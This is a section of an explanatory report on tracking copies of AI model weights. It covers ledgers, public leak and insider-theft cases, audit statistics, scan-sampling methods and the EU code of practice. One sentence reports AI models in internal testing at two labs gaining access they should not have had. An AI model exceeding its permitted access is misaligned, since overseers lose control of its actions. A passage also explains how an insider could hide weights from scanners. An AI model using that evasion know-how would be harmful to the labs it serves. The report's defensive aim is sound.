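Specialized hardware can do some of the recording, so the lab doesn't have to rely on ordinary software and its administrators for that part. Nagaraj proposes running training and serving in the protected area of a chip. After each update, the chip would sign a statement containing hashes of the old weights, the change to them and the training data. Someone who controlled the rest of the computer couldn't forge this statement.

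Nagaraj's guarantee depends on three assumptions: the protected area works correctly and keeps its signing key secret, whoever receives the model's outputs rejects any without a valid signature, and nobody alters the outputs after they leave the protected area. Nagaraj considers the last the most likely to fail in practice, because a company could run an approved model inside the chip and change its answers outside. Crosby and Wallach write that systems based on trusted hardware have to withstand attackers with complete physical access to the machine. The SL5 draft standard notes that chip makers generally don't promise this protection.

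To track copying, such hardware would probably be most useful between the stored weights and everything else. A device there could count the bytes each machine reads and sign its own log, which a storage administrator couldn't switch off or edit. The lab would still have to rule out ways around the device, such as a backup connection or a removable disk. Like any read log, the device's log couldn't show whether a server kept a copy of what it read.

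## What do leaks and insider cases show?

In most public cases of leaked or stolen secrets, the organization learned of its loss from an outsider, even when its own records contained the evidence. Only two well-known cases involve the weights of a leading model, and in both, the weights leaked through recipients the developer had approved. The other cases concern chip designs, source code, research data and intelligence documents, but the same record-keeping failures could happen with weights.

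### Two models that authorized recipients leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta did not publish the weights, but according to VentureBeat, academics and other researchers could get them under a research license if Meta approved them, case by case. About a week later someone with approved access posted the weights online. That June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company's vetting appeared to have been minimal. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes their complaint that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight."

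Meta must have had some record of the people it approved, but a list of names doesn't identify a leaker. If every recipient downloads identical files, the leaked copy has the same hash as all the others and could have come from anyone on the list. The list also goes out of date once recipients start making new models from the weights. Stanford University, an approved recipient, fine-tuned LLaMA to make a model called Alpaca. Meta could not have searched Stanford's disks for derivatives, so a complete ledger would have depended on Stanford to report them.

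Film studios mark each preview copy they send to critics so that they can trace a leak. A lab could do the same by slightly changing a secret set of weights in a different pattern for each recipient and recording the pattern in that copy's ledger entry. Telling 1,000 recipients apart takes only ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so a model with 65 billion weights has room to repeat each bit many thousands of times. The repetition is necessary because compression and fine-tuning would blur the pattern. However, two recipients who compared their copies could find the weights that differ and scramble them to obscure the mark.

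The second leak involved a watermarked copy. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. It matched or beat the best open model from the French company Mistral in most of users' tests, according to The Decoder, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized version of an old model. Mistral had built that model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

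Mensch did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer, and the customer may simply have admitted the leak. Mistral identified the source of its leak within days, while Meta apparently has never identified the source of its own.

In both cases the leaker revealed the leak by posting the model. A ledger would have given investigators a better start, but it would not have prevented or detected either leak, because the developer had meant to hand over each copy and the recipient still had it afterward. Attested key release would probably have helped Mistral more. If the customer's machines could decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware, its employee would never have had a readable file to post. Meta could not have used the same protection as easily, because academics wanted the weights so they could study the model's internals and modify it.

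### Closed weights in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft or leak of a closed frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Two incidents in the spring of 2026 came fairly close.

In April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of its vendors. The company had limited the model to about 40 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

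Access to a model is much less serious than possession of its weights, because the company can close an account. This case would not have appeared in a ledger of copies, since people can use a model without creating or moving a copy. But Lindner's argument also applies to weights. If a lab gave 40 companies a copy each, the ledger would gain only 40 entries, but thousands more people might be able to leak the model.

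In May, the hacking group TeamPCP stole 450 of Mistral's code repositories and threatened to publish them unless somebody bought them. The repositories contained source code and training data, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach, which it linked to a contaminated software development kit, and said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

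A ledger could be very useful after a theft like this one. Developers sometimes leave small weight files, such as adapters or test checkpoints, in the same folders as their code. A lab that searched its repositories for weights daily could check within minutes whether the thieves had taken any. Without a daily search, it would have to go through all 450 repositories during the emergency and might not have a reliable record of what they contained on the day of the theft.

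### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, though it did not involve weights. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files containing confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. He copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which the indictment says helped him avoid immediate detection.

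Google was logging employees' network activity the whole time, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and a separate system monitored certain transfers out of its network. Automated tools and analysts regularly checked login and building-access data for signs of malicious activity. Google restricted its most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their jobs, including Ding.

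| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to his first personal account |
| June 2022 | A Chinese startup offers him the job of chief technology officer |
| May 2, 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| By May 30, 2023 | He has founded his own company in China |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account, while in China |
| December 8, 2023 | Google has noticed the new uploads and questions him; he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
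| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns that he presented as his company's chief executive at a Beijing investor conference, searches his history and finds the earlier uploads |

Google noticed the December uploads within six days. It found the earlier uploads 19 months after they began and nearly eight months after they ended, and only because it had heard about the conference. Its logs contained the evidence the investigators needed, but nobody had recognized it.

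Google's failure to catch the earlier uploads looks worse in hindsight than it probably was. Its staff transfer huge numbers of files for ordinary reasons, and a PDF of somebody's notes doesn't look like a chip design. Picking one person out of everybody's traffic is much harder than searching that person's history once there is a reason to suspect them. But Google had a reason by December 8, and if it had searched his whole history that day, it would have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner.

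Ding declared in a signed statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential information. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which must have been after he signed. The files were still in his first account when the FBI searched it in January 2024. If an employee promises to delete a copy, the lab should therefore keep the ledger entry open until somebody has checked that the copy is gone. For a copy on a personal account, that may require a court order.

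Some of Google's other records falsely indicated that Ding was at his office. On three days in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance while he was in China. The door system recorded the badge, not the person using it. Security cameras showed who it was, but investigators didn't look at the footage until December 29. A rule requiring two people to approve each copy of a model has the same weakness if colleagues lend each other their hardware keys.

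Even the amount taken was hard to determine. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number of confidential files in the account at more than 500, and the indictment eleven months later put it at more than 1,000. Someone presumably had to read the documents and decide which were confidential. Stolen weights would be easier for investigators to identify, because a ledger lists every version and they can check what they find with a hash or a lineage test.

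A ledger of copies would not have caught Ding, because his PDFs were new documents that matched no recorded file. But his method would be nearly useless for stealing a model, because the weights are too large. Prosecutors said at trial that he took more than 2,000 pages, which probably came to less than a gigabyte, while the 4-bit version of the trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes. An output-rate limit that would delay the model's theft by years would have let Ding's files through in a few days.

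In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand. The judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Investigators can use upload logs to establish what left a company and when, but the logs are little help in proving whom the thief meant to benefit.

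On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

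In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of stealing trade secrets about its AI system Grok to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarizes the allegations. xAI says Li sold about $7 million of company stock and quit three days later. When the company confronted him, it says, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks. No court appears to have ruled on whether these claims are true.

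The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is that Li broke his confidentiality agreement and a certificate connected with his departure. Companies commonly ask people who leave to certify that they have kept nothing. Like Ding's statement, such a certificate gives the company grounds to sue but is not reliable evidence of where its files are.

The alleged attempt to cover tracks is more relevant to a ledger, because a tamper-evident log on someone else's machine should make such an attempt fail. Such a log would help a lab most with people who are about to leave, since both Ding and, by xAI's account, Li had plans elsewhere when they took the files. When someone resigns, the lab could automatically review their large reads and transfers from the past year. In Ding's case, that review would have covered several months of his earlier uploads.

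The case and an FBI investigation were both still open in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*. By then SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, owned xAI. On June 15, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time, this time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Lin reasoned that asking a new employee about past work is different from encouraging theft. The ruling illustrates that a company may be able to do little about a secret once a rival might have it, even when the company believes it knows who took the secret.

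### The link that opened 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed the company's private data while sharing open-source models online. The download link they published contained an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for stored files. The researchers meant to share only the models, but the token opened the entire storage account. Computer Weekly's *38TB Microsoft data leak highlights risks of oversharing* reports that the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of employees' workstations, passwords, secret keys and 30,000 internal messages.

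According to Microsoft's timeline, which Paganini reproduces, the researchers published the token on July 20, 2020, and it was set to expire on October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it to October 2051. The security company Wiz found the problem on June 22, 2023, during a general scan of the internet for exposed storage, and Microsoft canceled the token two days later.

The link had been public for almost three years. Someone with a one-gigabit connection could have downloaded all 38 terabytes in about three and a half days. It is not publicly clear whether anyone did. CPO Magazine's *Data Leak by Microsoft AI Researchers Exposes 38TB of Private Internal Data* notes that Microsoft, in its account of the incident, did not say whether outsiders had accessed the data.

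A ledger would have helped most in this case. Nobody intended the public link to give access to workstation backups. If any of those backups had contained model weights, the weights would have been unregistered copies, and a routine search of the storage account could have found them years before Wiz found the backups. The account was large enough to hold 76 copies of the 4-bit version of the trillion-weight model.

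The tokens were also missing from any central list. Wiz, quoted in Vumetric's *Microsoft leaks 38TB of private data via unsecured Azure storage* (2023), warned that such tokens are "very hard to track" because Microsoft's cloud offered no central way to manage them. A ledger of file locations alone would have listed this storage account as an ordinary internal location. The ledger therefore also needs to record the standing permissions on each location, especially those that work without a named account.

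The token's expiry date is also a useful warning, because it blocked access for only about a day before someone renewed the token. That person probably wanted the public download to keep working and chose a distant date to avoid renewing it again. A lab that lets custodians renew research copies should limit each renewal, perhaps to 90 days, and ask for a second approval after several renewals.

### Edward Snowden and the missing count

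Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, copied large numbers of classified documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The agency could not establish how much he had taken, even though it had far more money for security than any AI lab had then and keeping secrets was central to its work.

Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said in late 2013 that Snowden had given reporters between 50,000 and 200,000 documents. The US House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had removed about 1.5 million, roughly 7.5 to 30 times as many. Part of the gap may be documents he took but never passed on, but part comes from the difficulty of telling which documents he copied and which he, or software he was running, had only opened.

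James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2014 that Snowden apparently had not obtained some of the material officials first thought he had. Snowden said the same year that he had deliberately left traces to help investigators distinguish the documents he took from those he only looked at, but that investigators seemed to have missed the traces. He had an interest in making the damage look smaller, while officials had reason to be cautious. Neither side could produce a record that settled what he had taken, partly because the site in Hawaii had not yet installed the NSA's newest software for monitoring staff.

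Investigators needed a record of what left the building. A list of every document would not have helped, because the originals were all still in place. Similarly, a lab that logged full reads but not outgoing data might know after a break-in that an intruder's program had read 30 versions of its models, but not how many the intruder had taken, if any. It would have to assume the worst, as the intelligence agencies did.

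Snowden also had unusually wide access because he had worked as a system administrator, a role that labs need to fill too. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026, AI models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access they should not have had, so labs have good reason to count AI systems among their insiders.

### Which failures would a ledger fix?

The cases fall into four groups, although some of them fit only loosely.

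| Failure | Case | Time until discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized copy passed on | LLaMA | About a week after Meta began sharing it | Somebody posted it publicly |
| Authorized copy passed on | Mistral's Miqu | Unknown | Somebody posted it publicly |
| Access logged but not reviewed in time | Ding at Google | 19 months | Google heard about his startup |
| Unregistered copy | Microsoft's workstation backups | 35 months | An outside company's scan |
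| Access never fully logged | Snowden | Months | Press reports |

Li's case is hard to classify without knowing what xAI's logs contained. The two 2026 incidents don't fit either, because one involved use of a model and the other was a break-in from outside.

A ledger with regular searches directly addresses unregistered copies, which were the problem only in Microsoft's case. The ledger would also help trace a copy that an authorized recipient passed on, if each copy carried its own mark. The other two kinds of failure require complete logs of reads and outgoing data, and people with time to examine them. These failures can occur together, as they did when two hard drives vanished from Los Alamos in 2000.

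The five cases in the table are too few and too biased a sample to show what share of failures are unregistered copies or how often thieves get caught. Each case became public because someone did something visible. Two leakers posted their models, Ding pitched his company to investors, and Snowden went to the press. Wiz was looking for exposed data to report. A spy service that stole a model and secretly ran it on its own machines would have no reason to draw attention to the theft.

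For the same reason, the lack of confirmed thefts in 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence that there were none. Suppose that thieves had secretly taken weights five times, and that each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, the figure would be only 3%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and a company that discovered a theft might keep it quiet.

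Court cases are also a biased sample. Prosecutors could charge Ding because Google had logs of what he uploaded and when. If an employee takes files from a company without such logs, there may be too little evidence for a charge, and possibly nothing to make anyone suspicious. Public cases therefore probably make company logs look better than they are, and "access never logged" is likely more common than its one row in the table suggests.

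## How much could such an account miss?

Nobody appears to have published how many copies of model weights a lab's own account would miss in an ordinary month. Leaks and court cases can't supply that number because they show only how particular secrets got out. A lab could estimate it with methods that nuclear inspectors, auditors and wildlife biologists use, and audits of other inventories suggest what the lab might find.

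### Five kinds of error

Material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant comes largely from imprecise measurement. Software can count files exactly, so errors in a weight ledger have other causes.

An unregistered copy is the most dangerous error. A researcher might save a 4-bit version to a shared server with a command that doesn't create an entry. The same thing happens with hardware. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should More Effectively Manage and Secure Its Inventory* (2026) reports that 677 laptops sat in storage for eight months before staff properly inventoried them. (An OIG, or office of inspector general, is a US agency's internal watchdog.)

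An entry for a copy that doesn't exist, such as a checkpoint that an automatic rule has deleted, does not expose any weights. But the records look the same when a drive has been stolen, and only an investigation can distinguish the two, which took months in the case of the Los Alamos disks.

A derivative model can pass every count even if the ledger lists the wrong parent. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the lab's best model, and a faulty script records a small public model as the parent. The ledger has one entry, storage has one file, and the hashes match, but the lab will protect the file only as much as it would a public model. A lineage test would expose the mistake, but only if someone thought to test a file that already had an entry.

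Outdated location records cause trouble in emergencies. When a site closes, staff might move a backup drive to another vault without updating its entry, which still lists the old address and a custodian who has since left. If the lab suddenly had to destroy that drive, people would search the wrong building.

Finally, scans don't reach some places, such as a drive in a drawer, a customer's classified network, or a folder the scanning software skips. Any of the other errors can go undetected there indefinitely.

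### What auditors find in real inventories

The nearest evidence comes from audits of government equipment and from tests of software that compiles inventories.

GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) describes a good way to test an inventory. Auditors visited companies that hold US Air Force equipment, where they tried to find the item for each record in one sample and the record for each item in another. The table shows three of the five sites.

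| Site | Records checked | Records with errors | Items picked on site | Items without a traceable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon, Tucson | 53 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Reliance Test & Technology, Eglin Air Force Base | 58 | 14 | 38 | 4 |
| Standard Aero, San Antonio | 68 | 31 | 36 | 27 |

The Tucson records cover pods that attach to aircraft, and GAO eventually verified all 187 of them. The other two sites come under a different system, which has no serial numbers. If a contractor holds several identical items and returns one, the Air Force can't tell which item's record to update. All 14 errors at Eglin involved items the contractor had already returned. A ledger of model weights without a separate number for each copy would have the same problem.

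GAO could generalize from its sample of records to all the records at each site, but not from the items it picked out by eye. Unregistered things pose this problem in general, because nobody has a list of them from which to draw a random sample.

Records of property held by others seem especially unreliable. In a separate audit, GAO tested 270 records of property that contractors had acquired for the Defense Department and found errors in 116. The US National Archives (NARA) had trouble tracking its computers and phones after a contractor left in 2022 without handing over complete data about them. NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined all 25,000-plus records in the tracking system. Over 2,500 had no asset tag, 78% had no name for the person holding the device, and some still listed former employees. A lab that leaves copies with cloud companies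 or government customers should probably check the records of those copies first.

Organizations can keep inaccurate or incomplete records even of classified equipment. For DoD OIG's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024), auditors telephoned 26 people at one defense agency who had been issued classified phones, tablets or laptops. Three devices had serial numbers that didn't match the inventory. Two more had been returned to the agency but were still listed as issued. None of the four audited organizations recorded all six details that the rules require.

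DOJ OIG's *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Inventory Management* (2024) reports that the FBI put tracking labels on computer cases but not on the drives inside. When staff removed a drive to destroy it, the label stayed with the case, even if the drive held Top Secret files. Field offices didn't always say how many drives they had shipped, so the destruction site couldn't confirm that they had all arrived. Some drives waited there for up to 21 months in a building that 395 people could enter, and a supervisor confirmed that the team wouldn't notice if someone took a few. A lab would make the same mistake if its ledger listed servers rather than the copies of the weights on them.

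Even the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not manage its computer equipment effectively, according to its inspector general's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Information Technology Asset Management*.

These error rates don't transfer directly to AI labs, because auditors tend to look where they expect problems, several of the samples were small, and people have to update many equipment records by hand. Software that scans files is a closer comparison. Researchers have thoroughly tested one kind, tools that automatically produce a software bill of materials, which is a list of the outside components in a program.

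In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three of these tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every component. On JavaScript, cdxgen listed 98.72% of the components, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. On Rust, Syft listed all of them.

The low scores mostly reflect a decision about what to count. Syft and Trivy leave out many components that only developers use, though neither does so consistently. A built-in rule makes cdxgen skip any lockfile in a folder named "examples." It also guesses at components from file names and sometimes misreads a code comment and lists a component that doesn't exist.

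*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six tools on 3,287 projects. On average, the tools' lists of components agreed only 7.84% to 12.77% of the time, depending on the programming language. The main problems remained when the researchers repeated the test with versions from a year later.

Scanning for weights should be easier, because the files are huge and there are far fewer of them. But a lab's scanner will also have a list of folders to skip and a definition of what counts as weights, so a report that it found nothing means little to someone who hasn't seen that list and definition.

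### Inspecting a sample

A lab can scan all its cloud storage, so it needs sampling mainly for items people have to inspect by hand, such as loose drives and old laptops. An outside auditor with only a week on site would also have to sample.

Suppose there are *N* places to look and *d* of them each contain a hidden copy. If inspectors choose *n* places at random, each copy has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all of them escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself *d* times. To keep it down to a chosen level β, the inspectors need to visit about

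*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

places. The table gives the results for 10,000 places and a 5% chance of missing every copy. These numbers are illustrations, as are the others in the rest of this section unless they come from a named source.

| Hidden copies | Places to inspect |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 2 | about 7,800 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread sloppiness, but it can easily miss a single hidden copy. A thief needs only one copy, so sampling gives little assurance against theft.

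Nuclear inspectors have an easier version of this problem, because a thief may have to empty several containers to get enough plutonium, while a single copy of model weights is always enough. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA aims to find at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity. If a store has 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a thief has to empty eight of them to get 8 kg, and inspectors need to check only about 310. A thief would do better to choose the fullest containers, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes an operator who empties as few as possible. With 4 kg in each container, two would be enough, and inspectors would have to check about 780.

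The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that a sample with no defects never rules out defects in the rest. If inspectors check 300 of the 10,000 places and find no copies, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the places contain one, which still allows for nearly 100 copies.

Repeated sampling helps somewhat. If inspectors check 1,000 random places every month, they have a 10% chance of finding a single hidden copy each month and about a 72% chance over a year. They could cover everything in ten months by never checking the same place twice, but then an insider could move a copy to a place they had already checked.

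### Comparing two scans

A lab can also estimate how many copies its scans have missed by comparing two scans. Biologists count wild animals similarly. They mark and release some, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) describes the general method, which combines incomplete lists of the same population and tracks which members appear on more than one.

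Say one scan finds 90 unregistered copies, another finds 80, and 72 copies are on both lists. The first scan found 72 of the second scan's 80 copies, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all the copies that exist, the total is

90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

The scans found 98 different copies between them (90 + 80 − 72), so about two remain.

This estimate has a margin of error even when the method's assumptions hold. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a formula for the margin and a real example. Two automated searches of 2,000 prediction markets for the same kind of market flagged 49 and 56, with 30 in common. The estimated total was 91, with a 95% range of 78 to 104. The same formula gives the lab a range of about 97 to 103 copies, so as many as five could be missing from the account.

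A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the two scans miss copies independently. If the same copies are hard for both scans to find, the estimate is too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this often happens with lists of patients and in population surveys. It could easily happen in a lab, where some copies are in a standard format and others are not:

| | Copies | Scan 1 finds | Scan 2 finds | Both find |
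|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Unusual format | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 82 |

From the totals, the lab would estimate 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122 copies. Since the scans found 118, it would conclude that they missed about four, when they actually missed 82.

Statisticians can allow for some of this. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes how to calculate a range for the total from assumed limits on how strongly the lists depend on each other. In the example with 90 and 80 copies, the second scan found 72 of the copies the first had found and missed 18, odds of 4 to 1. Among the copies the first scan missed, the second found eight and missed an unknown number. If its odds were again 4 to 1, it missed two. If its odds were ten times worse, it missed 20. The lab can't tell from the scans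 which is right, so it has to decide how bad the odds could plausibly be.

No such limit helps when every scan misses the same copies. Prado and colleagues found that Syft and Trivy both produce an empty list when a project has no lockfile, so comparing the two would show perfect agreement. A lab should therefore use scans that work differently. For instance, one could search storage for large files while the other checks backup catalogs and the key service's records.

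The scans should also run at about the same time. If software deletes a checkpoint between the two scans, the checkpoint appears on only one list, which makes the estimate too high.

### Planting test copies

A lab can measure its scanner's miss rate more directly by hiding test files and counting how many the scanner finds. The people running the search shouldn't know where the files are. Planting real weights would create the risk the lab wants to avoid, so it could plant a fine-tuned public model instead and add that model's fingerprint to the list the scanner looks for.

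If the search finds all 60 of 60 planted files, the lab can be 95% confident that the scanner's detection rate is above about 95%, because a scanner with a lower rate would find all 60 less than 5% of the time:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the lab misses one planted file, it can claim only about 92%. To claim 99%, it has to plant about 300 files and find them all, which matches a rule of thumb for product testing in Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*.

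If ten unregistered copies exist, a scanner with a 95% chance of finding each one still has a 40% chance of missing at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, the scanner would have to detect about 99.5% of copies, and the lab would need to plant about 600 test files to verify that rate.

The result applies only to copies like the planted ones, in similar places. A test with 60 files in ordinary cloud folders doesn't measure how well the search finds copies in snapshots, on laptops or in encrypted archives. A lab that wanted the same assurance for five types of storage would need to plant 60 files in each, or 300 altogether. People also tend to plant files in places they have thought of, and forgotten copies are often somewhere else.

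### The cost of false alarms

A more sensitive scanner finds more copies but also raises more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of a million large files, staff must investigate 1,000 false alarms. A million is plausible, since the checkpoints of one model can come to 200,000 files. At half an hour per file, the work would take one person about three months. If the scanner also flagged ten real unregistered copies, about 99% of the investigations would turn up nothing.

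Later scans can raise far fewer alarms, because the scanner can store the hash of each file someone has cleared and skip that file. If staff and software create 20,000 large files a day, the same error rate produces only 20 new alarms a day.

The lab could run a second test on everything the first one flags. If the second test wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about ten of every 1,000 false alarms would remain. But both tests would then have to flag a real copy for the lab to find it. If each test catches 95% of real copies, the two together catch about 90%. Lineage tests rarely confuse unrelated models, so most of the remaining false alarms would probably come from encrypted files that no test can read.

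A weight scanner could also give each finding a confidence score, so that investigators start with the most likely copies. The tool cdxgen does this for software components, assigning 0.25 to a component inferred from a file name and 1.0 to one from a lockfile.

A case at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows that discrepancies can take months to resolve. MeriTalk (2026) reports on a watchdog's review of more than 32,000 devices that the IRS had assigned to departing employees. In November 2025 the IRS listed 1,308 of them as unreturned. It later found 714, but 594 were still missing in April 2026.

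### When somebody hides the copy

Repeated scans reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If each scan misses 10% of copies by chance, one scan of 1,000 copies misses about 100, while three independent scans together miss about one. But a scanner that skips folders named "examples" will miss the copies in them every time it runs.

An insider can use an otherwise harmless gap in the scan to hide a copy. Anyone who can read the scanner's settings can put a copy in a folder that it ignores. If the scanner examines only files larger than 1 GB, an engineer can split the 4-bit version of the trillion-weight model into 5,000 pieces of 100 MB and spread them over many folders. Encrypting the pieces with a private key would defeat the lineage tests. The engineer could also move the copy just before each scan, much as a nuclear operator might borrow material from another plant during an inspection.

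A lab can make hiding harder by scanning several systems at once, at unpredictable times, and by keeping the scanner's settings from people who work with weights. It could also compare the space in use on each disk with the total size of the files it can account for. This is the closest equivalent to weighing plutonium, and it works best on small devices. A 500 GB copy would fill half of a 1-terabyte laptop disk. But in the earlier example, the lab holds about 3,530 terabytes for this model alone. A hidden copy would be 0.014% of that, so an error of that size in the totals could conceal it.

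The methods for estimating missed copies also become less reliable when someone is hiding a copy. Planted files show how well the scanner finds copies that nobody has tried very hard to hide. Two scans will both miss a copy if the person hiding it knows how both work. Random inspection is more reliable because nobody can predict where the inspectors will look, but the inspectors still have to recognize the copy when they see it.

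Nagaraj proves a related limit for monitoring AI models that keep learning while in use. At any finite precision, some changes to the weights are too small to detect. Nagaraj concludes that continuous monitoring can narrow the role of periodic inspections but can't replace them.

### What a lab could certify

With enough evidence, a lab could make several useful claims. It would have to state which systems and which date or period each claim covers.

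| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Every ledger entry matched a copy on November 30 | A check of every entry, including drives in vaults |
| A full scan of these 14 storage systems found no unregistered copies | The scan's results, its settings and a list of what it skipped |
| The scan detects at least 95% of copies like our test files, with 95% confidence | A blind test in which it found all 60 planted files |
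| No more than 100 GB left through these connections this year | A hardware limit, or complete logs of outgoing data |

Together, the second and third claims come close to ruling out unregistered copies on these systems. The chance that no copies remain depends on how many there were to begin with as well as on the detection rate, so a 95% detection rate doesn't make that chance 95%. After a clean scan, a lab that usually finds dozens of unregistered copies should be less confident that none remain than a lab that usually finds none.

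The last claim is especially useful because it covers copies that no inventory can detect. If only 100 GB has left over those connections, nobody can have sent the whole 500 GB version through them. The claim doesn't cover smaller files or drives that people carry out.

An account of this kind cannot show that no other copy exists. A scan covers only the places it reads and the time when it runs, so someone could make a copy in the morning, take it away at noon and delete the traces before the nightly scan.

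Even nuclear accountants can't say precisely how much nuclear material exists worldwide. Siegel and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the uncertainty amounted to many thousands of weapons' worth, because the national and international authorities that keep the accounts don't fully combine or share them.

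## What must labs do, what do they disclose, and who can check?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for AI companies to keep something close to a ledger. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. American laws require much less.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable models adequately, and a voluntary code of practice specifies what that means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that follows the code has less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that shows compliance some other way.

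### The registry in the EU code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists six goals for protecting unreleased weights. One is "accountability over all copies" of stored weights. To achieve it, a company keeps a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that hold them.

The registry lists places, which doesn't quite match the goal of accounting for copies. If the 833 ledger entries in the trillion-weight example were spread over 14 storage systems, a registry with 14 lines would satisfy the wording, but it wouldn't show whether a system held one copy or 60. A researcher could add a copy to a listed server, and the registry would still be accurate.

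The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could reasonably ask for more. The code's measures are meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose, and a company that can't say how many copies a server holds is hardly accountable for all of them. But the code doesn't mention comparing the registry with storage, recording deletions or updating the registry by a deadline. It is stricter about access, requiring companies to recheck at least every six months which people and programs may reach the weights.

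The other five goals would make a ledger more useful:

- Companies control access to every device that stores weights, and an alert goes off if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.
- They encrypt weights in transit and in storage, and keep the keys in a dedicated security chip.
- They decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep data permanently. A maintenance job that saves unencrypted weights to a temporary folder would break this rule.
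- They use confidential computing "as appropriate."
- They restrict who can enter data centers, and regularly inspect them for unauthorized people and devices.

The code also suggests output-rate limits and calls for fewer people to have direct access to the weights. It gives no figure for either, unlike RAND's security levels.

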